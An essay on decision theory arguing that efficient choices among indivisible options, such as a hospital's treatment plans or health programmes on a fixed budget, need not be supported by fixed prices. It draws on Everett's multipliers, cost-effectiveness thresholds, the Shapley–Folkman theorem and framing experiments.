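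The fees in a money pump matter only if the agent cares about money, so the list of goods has to include money. Suppose the hospital's utility is √x + √y + m/100, where m is its money in thousands of dollars. B scores about 0.84 more than A or C before counting money, so the hospital would pay up to about $84,000 to move from either plan to B.

A trader might try to lead the hospital from A to C, then to B, and then back to A. The hospital pays nothing for the first swap, because A and C are equally good. It pays at most $84,000 for the second and demands at least $84,000 for the third, so the trader can't make a profit, however often they repeat the round trip.

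The proof assumes that the hospital's utility function stays the same and that the hospital knows what each swap will give it. The proof doesn't guarantee that the hospital will end up with the best holding it could have reached, because if it accepts every improvement as it comes, it might accept a swap that prevents a better one later. An agent with fixed prices can make the same mistake.

Yudkowsky counts a strategy as bad if another available strategy would have done strictly better, even when no trader is involved. If the hospital knows all the offers in advance, it can meet this standard by choosing the final holding with the most utility among those it could reach. No other reachable holding dominates that choice.

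### The two trades that add up to a loss

The trades from A to B, (−6, +4), and from C to B, (+4, −6), add up to the pure loss of (−2, −2). The table shows how a hospital with utility √x + √y responds to them at several holdings.

| Holding | Trade | New holding | Utility before | Utility after | Accepts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0) | (−6, +4) | (4, 4) | 3.16 | 4.00 | Yes |
| (0, 10) | (+4, −6) | (4, 4) | 3.16 | 4.00 | Yes |
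| (10, 10) | (−6, +4) | (4, 14) | 6.32 | 5.74 | No |
| (12, 2) | (−6, +4) | (6, 6) | 4.88 | 4.90 | Yes |
| (6, 6) | (+4, −6) | (10, 0) | 4.90 | 3.16 | No |

At (12, 2), the hospital accepts the first trade, which leaves it with six old people. It then refuses the second trade, which would take all six. At every other holding, it must also refuse at least one of the trades, because accepting both would leave it with two fewer people in each group and less utility than at the start.

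To make the second trade from C, a hospital that had moved from A to B would first have to move from B to C, a trade of (−4, +6) that it would refuse. Even if someone forced the hospital to make this trade, the three trades would total (−6, +4), the difference between A and B. The apparent loss of (−2, −2) comes from leaving out the middle trade. To make both original trades without the middle trade, someone would need two holdings, one at A and one at C, which they could then pool.

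The size of a trade matters as well. A hospital at B refuses the trade (+6, −4), which would take it back to A. It would accept half of that trade if that were available, because (7, 2) scores 4.06. The theorem of the alternative sums and rescales trades freely, but this hospital can reject a sum of trades it would accept separately, and accept half of a trade it would reject whole.

*A class of weighted Tchebycheff preference relations and multi-objective optimization* (Tan, Zhao and Xia, 2025) gives another example in which addition changes a ranking. The ranking uses each option's weighted distances from an ideal point, one for each objective. One option ranks at least as high as another if its first distance is no larger, the larger of its first two distances is no larger, and so on through the list. This ranking is transitive, and any option that no other option matches or dominates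 ranks best for some weights. It isn't always complete, because it can leave two options unranked.

In an example from Tan and colleagues, the weights are equal and two options have costs of (2.1, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.1). The options tie because the first cost and the larger cost are both 2.1 in each case. Adding (1, 4) to both gives (3.1, 6.1) and (3.1, 5.1), and the second option now ranks higher. So adding the same amounts to two options can change how they compare, even when the ranking is transitive.

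### Where the price went

The hospital has a rate of exchange when it holds B. With utility √x + √y, its marginal rate of substitution is √(y/x) old people per child, which is one for one at B. The rate would be a third of an old person per child if the hospital saved nine children and one old person, and three old people per child if it saved one child and nine old people.

In the picture, the line x + y = 8 passes through B with a slope that matches this rate. Every bundle the hospital likes at least as much as B is on or beyond the line, because (√x + √y)² is never more than 2(x + y), so a score of 4 requires at least eight survivors. At prices of one and one, B is the cheapest bundle that gives the hospital a score of 4.

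A and C are also beyond the line, since each saves ten people. At prices of one and one, they are worth more than B, but the hospital still prefers B. A plan that saved no old people would have to save sixteen children to be as good as B. The one-for-one rate applies only to very small swaps at B, and the swap from B to A isn't small.

For prices to support B, the same line would have to separate the better bundles from the menu. The separating-hyperplane theorem guarantees such a line only when both sets are convex. The set of better bundles is convex here because √x + √y is concave, but the menu isn't convex. The lack of supporting prices comes from the menu's shape, not from a flaw in the hospital's preferences.

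If the hospital could choose any point on the line between A and C, it would choose (5, 5), which scores 4.47. Equal prices support that choice. The supporting prices can differ between convex menus. Suppose the hospital can choose any non-negative amounts with x + 2y ≤ 12. It picks (8, 2), and the supporting prices make an old person worth two children. If on a separate occasion it can choose any non-negative amounts with 2x + y ≤ 12, it picks (2, 8), and the supporting prices make a child worth two old people.

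One utility function explains both choices, but no single pair of prices does. The lack of shared prices causes no waste as long as the results of the two choices stay separate. It also means we can't predict the second choice from the prices that fit the first.

A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* writes that "Pareto-optimal is not equivalent to utility weighting". A rule for choosing among lotteries might pick a Pareto-optimal one from every set on offer and still not match the choices of any fixed weighted sum, because different sets may need different weights.

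The thread's main example is the Nash bargaining solution, a rule for joint decisions by two people. It picks the option that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. The result is Pareto-optimal, but the weights that fit it change with the options available. A commenter who defended the theorem agreed, and replied that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist for the option the two people choose.

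Another comment in the discussion is about where the weights are supposed to come from. A person could choose an option that seems acceptable and then work backwards to weights that make it the best, but they would have done the hard part of the decision before finding the weights. Similarly, working out the prices at (8, 2) describes the hospital's choice but doesn't help the hospital make it.

### Prices on rescaled axes

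A defender of prices has a good reply to the example of B. Changing only the scale gives B supporting prices. If we measure each group by the square root of the number saved, A is at (3.16, 0), B is at (2, 2) and C is at (0, 3.16). At prices of one and one, B is then worth 4 and the others are worth 3.16 each.

Neussel and Stein study rescalings like this for problems where the aim is to minimise costs. Powers above one have the same effect on costs as roots have on benefits. Suppose the hospital has twelve patients in each group, and plan A leads to (2, 12) deaths, B to (8, 8) and C to (12, 2). A and C each total 14 deaths and B totals 16, so B looks worst. If we square the numbers before adding them, A and C each score 148 and B scores 128, so B is best.

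In the picture, adding the squares favors the option closest, in a straight line, to the point where nobody dies. B is about 11.3 units from that point, and A and C are both about 12.2 units away. Neussel and Stein point out that adding up powers of costs is equivalent to compromise programming, a method that looks for the option closest to an ideal point.

They also cite a result that generalizes this reply. If a menu is finite and all costs are positive, raising the costs to a high enough power gives every Pareto-optimal option supporting weights. Roots have a similar effect on the hospital's plans. Suppose the middle plan saves b people in each group, and utility is xʳ + yʳ, which economists call a CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") function. The table shows how large b must be for the middle plan to have the highest utility.

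| Power r | The middle plan beats A and C if b is greater than |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 1/3 | 1.25 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 |

With r = 1/4, even the plan that saves one of each wins.

This generality weakens the reply. If we can choose the scale after seeing the choice, we can find prices that support any Pareto-optimal option on a finite menu. Finding such prices therefore shows only that no other option dominates the chosen one, which the hospital's critics already knew. The original claim was that efficient choice reveals a rate of exchange between children and old people, and rescaling doesn't recover that rate.

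Rescaling can also remove supporting prices. If the middle plan saves six of each, it has supporting prices when we count lives. If we square the numbers saved, A becomes (100, 0), the middle plan (36, 36) and C (0, 100), and no prices make the middle plan the best. The hospital's options and choice haven't changed. Neussel and Stein consider smooth rescalings that transform each cost separately and keep lower costs better. They prove that only the convex ones always leave supported options supported. For benefits, the corresponding functions are concave, like the square root.

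The defender could avoid square roots by treating each successive child as a different good. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* allows that a person may prefer some particular apples to others. Similarly, the hospital could put a price of 1 on the first child it saves, 0.41 on the second, 0.32 on the third, and so on, with the same prices for old people. B then wins with a total of 4. But the price of a child now depends on how many other children survive, so the hospital still has no single relative value for a child and an old person.

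Rescaled amounts also fail Wentworth's condition for a measuring stick, which is that amounts must add up. Two hospitals that each save four children save eight in total. On the square-root scale, each hospital scores 2, for a sum of 4, but eight children score only about 2.83.

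## Indivisible options on a fixed budget

The hospital that picked B needed a nonlinear utility function because it cared about two groups of patients. An agent that wants only one thing and values every unit of it equally can also make choices that no set of prices supports, if it has a fixed budget and must buy each option whole.

Suppose a health agency has $10 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. Programme P costs $6 million and saves nine lives. Programmes Q and R cost $5 million each and save seven lives each. The agency can run each programme once or not at all. It can't afford P together with Q or R, since that would cost $11 million. Q and R together save fourteen lives, five more than P, so the agency buys Q and R. It has turned down the programme that saves the most lives per million dollars, 1.5, and bought two that each save 1.4.

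No price per life fits these decisions. Turning down P makes sense only if a life is worth at most about $667,000, and buying Q makes sense only if it is worth at least about $714,000. Yet no affordable set of programmes saves more than fourteen people, so the agency can't save more by moving the same money around, although Yudkowsky's argument implies that it could.

The theorem of the alternative guarantees an improvement if the agency can fund fractions of options. If it could cancel Q and a fifth of R, it would free $6 million for P. P would save nine people and the rest of R would save 5.6, for a total of 14.6.

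A price per life can explain the agency's choice among whole plans, but not its decisions on single programmes. Buying Q and R saves the most lives of any plan within the $10 million budget, so it is the best plan at any price above $800,000 per life. But P is already worth more than it costs at $800,000 per life, so no price that high can explain why the agency turned it down.

The agency's dollars are interchangeable, but they don't all have the same opportunity cost in lives. With $9 million, the agency could save only nine people, so its tenth million is worth five lives. An eleventh million would let it buy P and Q and save sixteen people, so that million would be worth two lives. Yudkowsky expects a single price to fit because he thinks interchangeable dollars all have the same opportunity cost.

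### How much Yudkowsky's caveats cover

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes two ways in which large options can keep Robert from taking every option that is good value. In one, an option would save 100,000 lives for $200 million, but Robert has only $100 million, so he can't take it even though it costs only $2,000 per life. Yudkowsky concludes that Robert will take every good-value option only if the options are "small enough or granular enough".

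In the other case, Robert has $4 million left after taking his best opportunities. The next option would save fifteen people for $5 million, so he settles for one that saves eight people for $4 million. Yudkowsky says Robert still acts like someone who values a life at $500,000, because he buys all the best options he can afford.

Unlike the $200 million option, P was within the agency's budget. The words "small enough or granular enough" still cover this case, since P would use 60% of the budget, but Yudkowsky doesn't say how small an option must be.

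His account of the leftover money doesn't fit the agency. It assumes that Robert buys the best options first and that only his last purchase looks odd. An agency that worked this way would buy P, have only $4 million left, which is too little for Q or R, and save nine people instead of fourteen.

Yudkowsky's own example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one of Robert's earlier purchases saved three people for $1 million, which is good value if the cutoff is $500,000 per life. That purchase and his last one together save eleven people for $5 million. He could cancel both and save fifteen with the option he thought he couldn't afford.

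So Yudkowsky acknowledges the exception but understates it. Indivisible options can change which purchases are best from the start, and an agent that chooses by price and then spends whatever is left of its budget may save far fewer people than it could.

### Budgets that no price reaches

In *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), Hugh Everett, a physicist who had moved into operations research, showed what prices can still do for indivisible options. His method sets the budget aside at first and charges for money instead. Let u be the number of lives that each million dollars must save to be worth spending. The agency looks for the plan with the highest value of

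lives saved − u × cost in millions.

The agency then checks what this plan costs. It raises u and tries again if the plan is over budget, and lowers u if the plan leaves money unspent.

Everett's main theorem is that any plan this method selects saves the most lives possible for what it costs. Suppose another plan saved more lives and cost no more. Its charge would be no larger, so its score would be higher, and the method would not have selected the first plan. Everett calls the method "fail-safe" for this reason, though he warns that it won't always find a solution. The proof doesn't require smooth functions or divisible options.

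The table shows the best plan for each budget and the values of u at which Everett's method selects that plan, ties included.

| Budget, in $ millions | Best plan | Lives saved | Values of u that select it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 5 | Nothing | 0 | 1.5 or more |
| 5 to less than 6 | Q or R | 7 | None |
| 6 to less than 10 | P | 9 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| 10 to less than 11 | Q and R | 14 | None |
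| 11 to less than 16 | P with Q or R | 16 | Exactly 1.4 |
| 16 or more | P, Q and R | 23 | 1.4 or less |

When u is slightly above 1.4, the method selects P and spends $6 million. When u is slightly below 1.4, it selects all three programmes and spends $16 million. At exactly 1.4, plans that cost $6 million, $11 million and $16 million tie. The agency's $10 million budget falls between the first two amounts.

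Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, report that suitable prices don't exist for many practical problems. The standard results that guarantee such prices require a convex set of options, so they don't cover a list of separate options, the case that interested Everett most.

A price that misses the budget can still set an upper limit on the lives the agency can save. At u = 1.4, P has the highest score of any plan, 9 − 8.4 = 0.6. The charge on a plan within the budget is at most 14, so the plan can't save more than 14.6 lives. The programmes save whole numbers of people, so the maximum is 14. Q and R together save 14, so they are the best purchase, even though the price doesn't select them.

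The bound of 14.6 lives is also the most the agency could save if it could fund fractions of programmes. For independent programmes like these, some price selects a plan exactly when no fractional plan of the same cost would save more lives. Q and R together fall 0.6 lives short of the bound, so no price selects that plan.

Brooks and Geoffrion suggest reading the fractions as probabilities. The agency could buy P alone with probability one fifth, and both P and Q otherwise. On average it would save 14.6 people and spend $10 million, but four times out of five it would spend $11 million. If the limit applies every time, every plan in the lottery must cost at most $10 million. No such plan saves more than the fourteen people saved by buying Q and R, so randomising can't do better.

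### The loss is less than one programme

Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, work out the fractional plan for a public agency with a fixed budget. The agency calculates each project's benefit per unit of cost and funds the projects in order, starting with the highest ratio. When the remaining money won't pay for the next project in full, the agency funds as much of that project as it can. That project's ratio is the "critical ratio", and projects with lower ratios receive nothing. The critical ratio is also the shadow price of the budget, meaning the added benefit per unit of a small increase in the budget.

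Their example has five projects and a budget of 70.

| Project | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |

The agency funds projects 4 and 3 and spends its last 20 on two thirds of project 2. The critical ratio is 2, and the total benefit is 180.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser assume that the agency can carry out any fraction of a project and that half a project brings half the benefit. They assume this to avoid the problem of indivisible projects and to avoid lotteries, which they consider inappropriate for public projects.

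Without the assumption, the agency can get a benefit of at most 160, and two plans achieve this. In one, it funds projects 1, 3 and 4, accepting a project with a ratio of 1 while turning down one with a ratio of 2. In the other, it funds projects 2 and 3, accepting a project with a ratio of 2 while turning down one with a ratio of 4. No critical ratio fits either plan, even though the agency wastes nothing with either.

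The way the agency builds the fractional plan also limits how much benefit it can lose by following a price. The agency splits only the project on which its money runs out, so the plan splits at most one project. If the agency leaves that project out, it follows the price exactly, stays within its budget, and loses only the benefit of the fraction, which is less than the benefit of the whole project. The best plan made of whole projects can't beat the fractional plan, so its lead over the price-following plan is also less than that one project's benefit.

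For P, Q and R, the fractional plan consists of all of P and four fifths of Q, which together would save 14.6 lives. Leaving out Q reduces the total to 9. The loss of 5.6 lives is less than the seven that all of Q would save, but it is more than a third of the plan's total.

The loss matters less when the programmes are smaller. Suppose the agency can divide each programme into equal pieces, such as separate clinics, each with its share of the programme's cost and lives saved. The agency buys pieces in order of their ratios until the next one doesn't fit the budget. The table gives average lives saved, so fractions are possible.

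| Pieces per programme | Following the price | Best plan of whole pieces | Fractional plan | Lives saved by one piece of Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 14 | 14.6 | 7 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 14 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 13.67 | 14 | 14.6 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 14.25 | 14.25 | 14.6 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 1.4 |

With five pieces, the agency spends its whole budget on complete pieces and loses nothing. Other numbers of pieces may leave a small loss, but never as much as one piece of Q. With a hundred pieces per programme, the loss would be less than 0.07 lives, or about 0.5% of the total.

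An agency with several limits, such as money, beds and nurses' hours, needs a price for each. Its fractional plan may split as many programmes as there are limits, so with three limits, leaving out the split programmes loses less than the full value of three programmes. The Shapley–Folkman theorem gives a related result for sums of sets that aren't convex.

The bound is weakest when one programme is large compared with the budget. An agency can get a better guarantee by first removing every programme that costs more than its whole budget. It then compares the programmes it would choose at the given price with the single programme that the fractional plan splits, and funds whichever saves more people. Together, the two options would save more people than the fractional plan, so the better one saves more than half as many. For the agency with $10 million, this guarantees only that it saves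 more than 7.3 people.

### Thresholds in health care

Health economists usually invert the critical ratio and express it as a cost per unit of health. Their standard unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year lived in poor health as less than one year.

*Cost–effectiveness analysis* (2016), a chapter in a book from the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, traces two rules to Weinstein and Zeckhauser. A health service can fund programmes in order of extra cost per extra QALY, lowest first, until its money runs out, or it can set a threshold and fund every programme whose extra cost per extra QALY is no higher. The threshold rule is more common because a health service rarely knows the cost per QALY of every programme it could fund.

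Both rules assume that programmes are divisible and have constant returns, so that doubling a programme doubles its cost and benefit. The rules can fail when these assumptions don't hold, as the five projects show. If an agency requires a ratio of at least 2, it accepts projects 2, 3 and 4, which together cost 80, but its budget is only 70. If it requires a ratio above 2, it accepts only projects 3 and 4 and leaves 20 unspent.

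Birch and Gafni (1992) argue in *Cost effectiveness/utility analyses* that the usual rules don't achieve the goals economists claim for them, although the rules may serve some managers' aims. In later work cited in the Observatory's chapter, they argue that the rules are unreliable because neither divisibility nor constant returns is likely to hold. Johannesson and Weinstein, in a reply reported in the same chapter, consider the rules an acceptable approximation.

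*Revisiting the decision rule of cost-effectiveness analysis under certainty and uncertainty* (2003) argues that health programmes can't be completely divisible because people aren't. This is true, but it doesn't show that using a threshold does much harm. If a health service can extend a treatment one patient at a time, the indivisible unit is one patient's treatment, and the bound on the loss is tiny compared with a national budget.

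Indivisibility matters more when a programme has a large fixed cost, such as building a new hospital wing. It also matters when fairness requires a health service to treat all patients with the same condition alike, because the service then can't fund a drug for only two thirds of them.

A manager who faces such options can compare specific swaps instead of using a threshold. To fund P, the agency would have to free at least $6 million. Cancelling only Q frees $5 million, which isn't enough. Cancelling both Q and R frees enough, but together they save fourteen lives and P saves only nine. The agency therefore keeps Q and R without needing a price.

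In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses a threshold to judge whether new medicines are worth their cost to the National Health Service. In April, after the government decided to raise the threshold, NICE (2026) told its committees to immediately start using a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in standard appraisals. NICE expects the change to lead it to recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. It already recommends about 70 a year, or 91% of those it evaluates.

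In Weinstein and Zeckhauser's model, the critical ratio follows from the budget and the available projects. If the agency with five projects had 90 to spend instead of 70, it would fund projects 2, 3 and 4 and half of project 1, and the critical ratio would fall from 2 to 1. By contrast, the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) gives ministers the power to set NICE's threshold directly. The government treats the threshold as a matter of public policy, reflecting how much of the health budget should go to new treatments.

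If the total budget stays the same, a higher threshold moves money from other care to new medicines. This improves overall health only if the new medicines bring more QALYs than the care they replace. Some respondents to the government's consultation worried that the population's health would get worse.

NICE also uses a much higher threshold, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, for treatments for ultra-rare diseases. Indivisibility probably doesn't explain this, since NICE applies the higher range to a whole class of treatments rather than to an occasional one that happens to fit the remaining budget. NICE says it uses the higher range because medicines for very small groups of patients are hard to create and test. A health service that only wanted to get the most QALYs from its current budget wouldn't pay more for this reason. Using two ranges makes sense if the service also wants companies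 to develop such medicines, or wants to help patients who would otherwise have no treatment.

### Can indivisibility explain a very wide spread?

Tengs, Adams and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, collected published cost-effectiveness estimates for the United States. They included any behaviour or technology that reduces the probability of premature death in a particular group of people. They defined cost-effectiveness as the net cost of the resources used per year of life saved, and revised the original estimates where they could to make them comparable. They reviewed about 1,200 documents and used 229.

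Their 587 interventions ranged from some that save more resources than they use to others that cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. Tengs and colleagues give these medians:

| Type of intervention | Median cost per year of life saved |
| --- | --- |
| All | $42,000 |
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |

The median cost for toxin control is almost 150 times the median for medicine. This range doesn't by itself show waste, because the list includes things a society could buy but doesn't, as well as things it does. The costs on Robert's list also vary widely, and he can avoid waste by choosing well from it.

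In a 1996 study, Tengs and John Graham, a risk analyst at Harvard, examined actual spending on 185 interventions. They took annual costs and effects from the literature and added estimates from experts, according to a summary from NCPA, an American think tank. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a chapter in the book *Priorities in Health*, reports that the interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life, or about $36,000 per year of life. Spending the same money on more cost-effective interventions could have saved twice as many years.

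The one-programme bound can be used to test whether indivisibility could explain the shortfall. If the researchers found the doubled total with whole programmes, indivisibility explains none of it. If they allowed fractions, leaving out the one split programme would lose less than that programme's full benefit. To account for the whole shortfall, a single programme would have to save more than 592,000 years of life, which is more than all 185 saved together, at an average of about 3,200 each.

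One of the NCPA's examples leads to the same conclusion. Plants that process phosphorus spent $2.8 million a year to control radioactive emissions, at a cost of $5.4 million per year of life saved, so they saved about half a year of life annually. A medical intervention with the median cost per year of life saved would achieve the same for about $10,000.

If an agency has a single budget and wants only to save years of life, it should never fund a programme when an unfunded one costs no more and saves more. So the emission controls could be part of an efficient plan only if no unfunded programme with the median medical cost-effectiveness cost between about $10,000 and $2.8 million a year. This is hard to believe, since many medical programmes can add a few patients at a time. Another of the NCPA's examples is a plan to put seat belts in only 3% of school buses, so even safety equipment doesn't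 have to be all or nothing.

Errors in the estimates could explain part of the spread. *Cost-benefit analysis*, a paper on indivisible projects and fixed budgets, points out that the benefit-cost ratio changes if an analyst counts an avoided cost as a benefit instead of subtracting it from costs. Tengs and colleagues used fixed definitions to reduce such differences. The remaining errors would have to be enormous to turn a cost of $19,000 into one of $2.8 million.

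A better explanation is that no single agent controls all this money. A regulator who orders a factory to reduce its emissions can't make the factory pay for a clinic instead. Each regulator and each hospital might use its own powers without waste while the country as a whole saves far fewer years of life than it could. Emission controls may also prevent illness and protect wildlife, and people may be less willing to accept risks that a factory imposes on them than risks they choose. These considerations might justify some of the extra cost, but a count of years of life saved doesn't include them.

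## Repeated choices whose results add up

Defenders of prices can reply that hardly any agent chooses only once. Suppose a hospital has two wards, each ward must carry out one of the three plans, and the hospital cares only about how many children and old people it saves in total. If both wards carry out B = (4, 4), the hospital saves 8 children and 8 old people. If one ward carries out A = (10, 0) and the other C = (0, 10), it saves 10 of each, which is two more children and two more old people than if it picks B in both wards.

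If one ward runs A and the other runs C, they average (5, 5) per ward, the same mix that beat B before. Switching from A to B in one ward and from C to B in the other changes the total by (−2, −2), which is now a real loss because the hospital has two results to pool.

The table shows every total the two wards can reach, with its score when utility is √x + √y.

| Plans in the two wards | Children and old people saved | Utility of the total | Status |
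| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and A | (20, 0) | 4.47 | Supported |
| A and B | (14, 4) | 5.74 | Unsupported |
| A and C | (10, 10) | 6.32 | Supported |
| B and B | (8, 8) | 5.66 | Dominated |
| B and C | (4, 14) | 5.74 | Unsupported |
| C and C | (0, 20) | 4.47 | Supported |

With one ward, this utility function ranks B highest. With two wards, the same function applied to the totals ranks the combination of A and C highest. The hospital wastes nothing, and its preferences are the same in both cases.

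The hospital would waste lives if it applied its utility function to each ward separately. In each ward, B would score 4 and A or C would score 3.16, so the hospital would choose B for both. Economists call this narrow bracketing, making each choice as if the agent's other choices didn't exist. An agent that brackets broadly compares whole combinations of choices. The hospital's nonlinear utility function does no harm when applied to the totals.

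### How often B can appear

Broad bracketing doesn't rule out unsupported choices. A and B together save (14, 4), and no other combination does at least as well for both groups. But (15, 5), the point halfway between (20, 0) and (10, 10), is better for both groups, so no prices support (14, 4). A hospital that gives children more weight could still choose (14, 4). If its utility from saving (x, y) is 2.5√x + √y, then (14, 4) scores 11.35, (20, 0) scores 11.18 and (10, 10) scores 11.07.

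With any number of wards, an undominated plan uses B at most once. If a plan uses B in two or more wards, the hospital can switch one of those wards to A and another to C. The combined result for those two wards rises from (8, 8) to (10, 10) and the other wards' results stay the same, so the hospital saves two more people in each group.

On these menus, no plan dominates one that uses B exactly once. Suppose k wards run A, one runs B and the rest run C. Without B, the hospital would need at least k + 1 wards running A to save as many children. That leaves no more wards running C than in the original plan, so the hospital would save at least four fewer old people. Another plan with one B can save more children only by running A in more wards and C in fewer. Plans with more than one B can't dominate the original plan either, since a plan with at most one B dominates each of them.

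A hospital with n wards therefore has n + 1 undominated totals that don't use B and n that use it once. Equal prices support all the totals without B, and no prices support the others. Even with a hundred wards, almost half of the undominated totals are unsupported, but they are very close to being supported. A plan with one B always saves two fewer people than a plan without B. That difference is 20% of the people saved when there is one ward and 0.2% when there are a hundred.

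### Choosing for one ward at a time

With fixed prices, each ward can decide alone. If every ward picks the plan worth most at the same positive prices, the hospital's total is also worth the most at those prices, because the value of a sum is the sum of the values, and so no other possible total can dominate it.

But prices may not be enough to produce the total the hospital wants. At equal prices, A and C tie, so a ward has no reason to prefer either. If a child's price is slightly higher, both wards pick A and save (20, 0). To reach (10, 10), someone has to tell one ward to run A and the other to run C.

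A hospital can also keep track of its running total. Suppose its utility is √x + √y and it doesn't know that more menus are coming. It picks B from the first menu. At the second menu, it picks A or C, because totals of (14, 4) and (4, 14) each give a utility of 5.74, while (8, 8) gives 5.66. If it picked A, it then picks C from a third menu and reaches (14, 14). It never picks B again, however many more menus arrive.

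With other utility functions, the hospital needs more foresight to avoid a dominated total. If the fourth root replaces the square root, (8, 8) scores 3.36 and (14, 4) scores 3.35, so the hospital picks B a second time and ends up with a dominated total. It took the first result into account, so it didn't bracket narrowly, but it didn't know about the second menu when it made its first choice.

A hospital that expects another menu can plan for it. Suppose it maximises the expected value of √x + √y. Starting with A gives a lower value than starting with B if no second menu comes (3.16 against 4), but a higher value if one does (6.32 against 5.74). The hospital should start with A or C if the chance of a second menu is above about 59%.

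The hospital's choice also depends on how many people are already safe. Suppose it will save s children and s old people whatever it picks from the menu. With utility √x + √y, it picks B only if s is less than 2.25, so three survivors in each group are enough to change its choice. If s is 1,000, B adds 0.126 to its utility and A adds 0.158. These gains are in almost exactly the same ratio as the lives saved, eight to ten, so the hospital chooses almost as if a child and an old person had equal fixed prices.

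This is a serious point in favour of prices, because an agent that considers its whole situation will often find that a single menu is too small a part of it to justify choosing an option like B.

### Why approximate prices return at scale

A similar result holds when the wards have different menus instead of identical ones. It follows from a theorem by the mathematicians Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman about adding sets. The sum of several menus is the set of all totals we can get by taking one option from each menu and adding them.

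Suppose the wards could run fractions of plans. By the Shapley–Folkman lemma, the hospital could reach any of the resulting totals using fractions in at most as many wards as there are goods, and whole plans in the rest. With two goods, at most two wards would need fractions, however many wards the hospital had.

The Shapley–Folkman theorem limits how far a fractional total can be from the nearest total that uses only whole plans. For each ward, we draw the smallest circle (or, with more goods, the smallest ball) that contains every plan on its menu. We then take as many of the largest radii as there are goods, square them and add them up. The distance is at most the square root of that sum. For the three-plan menu, the radius is √50, so the distance is at most √(50 + 50) = 10. Adding more wards with this menu doesn't change the limit.

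The theorem implies that every undominated plan has prices that approximately support it. If the hospital's chosen plan is undominated, no fractional plan saves more than ten extra people in each group. Otherwise, a whole plan within a distance of ten of that fractional plan would save more people in both groups than the chosen plan, and so dominate it. Fractional plans form a convex set, so a separating hyperplane gives non-negative prices, summing to one, at which no plan is worth over ten more than the chosen one.

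A limit of ten is too loose to be useful for two wards, since the best plan is worth only 10 at prices of one half each. With a thousand wards, the best plan is worth at least 5,000 at any such prices, so a gap of ten is very small. The theorem's limit is also cautious for this menu, since a plan with one B is worth only 1 less than the best at prices of one half each.

Economists first found this result while studying markets. The second fundamental theorem of welfare economics assumes convex preferences, but some people's preferences are not convex, such as those of people who would rather have ten apples or ten oranges than five of each. A small price change may make them switch from buying only apples to only oranges, so there may be no price at which demand matches supply.

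Suppose three such traders share fifteen apples and fifteen oranges. One can take ten apples and another ten oranges, which leaves the third with five of each. With 101 traders and 505 of each fruit, fifty can take ten apples each and fifty can take ten oranges each, so again only one trader gets five of each. Starr (*Quasi-Equilibria in Markets with Non-Convex Preferences*, 1969) proved a general result of this kind for economies in which people exchange goods they already own. The divergence from equilibrium has a bound that doesn't depend on the number of traders, so it is small relative to the market when the market is large enough.

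Like the one-programme bound for an agency with a single budget, this result shows that prices work well when no single choice is a large part of the total. But these prices are approximate and apply to one pooled problem, and a different collection of menus may need different prices.

### When results don't add up

So far, a child saved in one ward has counted the same as a child saved in the other. A hospital might instead think that it owes something to each ward's patients separately. It would then count four goods: children and old people in the first ward, and children and old people in the second. Picking B in both wards yields (4, 4, 4, 4). Picking A in the first and C in the second yields (10, 0, 0, 10), which doesn't dominate (4, 4, 4, 4) because no old people survive in the first ward and no children survive in the second.

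If the hospital adds the square roots of all four numbers, B in both wards scores 8 and the alternative scores 6.32. Judging each ward by itself now gives the right answer, because the hospital values each ward separately. An observer who sees the hospital pick B twice can't tell whether it has wasted lives without knowing whether it cares about the totals or about each ward.

Adding more wards doesn't restore approximate prices for this hospital, because each ward adds two goods, so the Shapley–Folkman limit grows with the number of wards.

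Results may also fail to add up because nobody can move them from one place to another. Suppose a charity sends one delivery to each of two villages, and each delivery contains ten crates of food, ten crates of medicine, or four of each. If the villages can trade crates, the charity should send food to one and medicine to the other, and each village can end up with five crates of each. If the road between them is closed, that plan leaves one village without medicine and the other without food, so sending four of each to both may be much better.

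If the villages can exchange crates but lose some on the way, the better kind of delivery depends on how many they lose. Each village can keep four crates of what it received and send six. To do as well as it would with a mixed delivery, it needs to receive at least four of the six crates the other village sends. So specialised deliveries are better for both villages if they lose less than a third of what they send.

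Timing can have the same effect as a closed road. A village that gets only food this month and only medicine next month can store some of the food. But next month's medicine won't help a patient who needs it now, even though the two deliveries add up in the charity's accounts.

### Two decisions on the same page

None of these excuses applies when one person makes several choices about money at the same time and receives the sum. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 150 students two hypothetical decisions of this kind and asked them to look at both before answering.

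In the first decision, the students chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. In the second, they chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble.

73% of the students chose both the sure gain and the gamble on losses. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Only 3% picked it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one.

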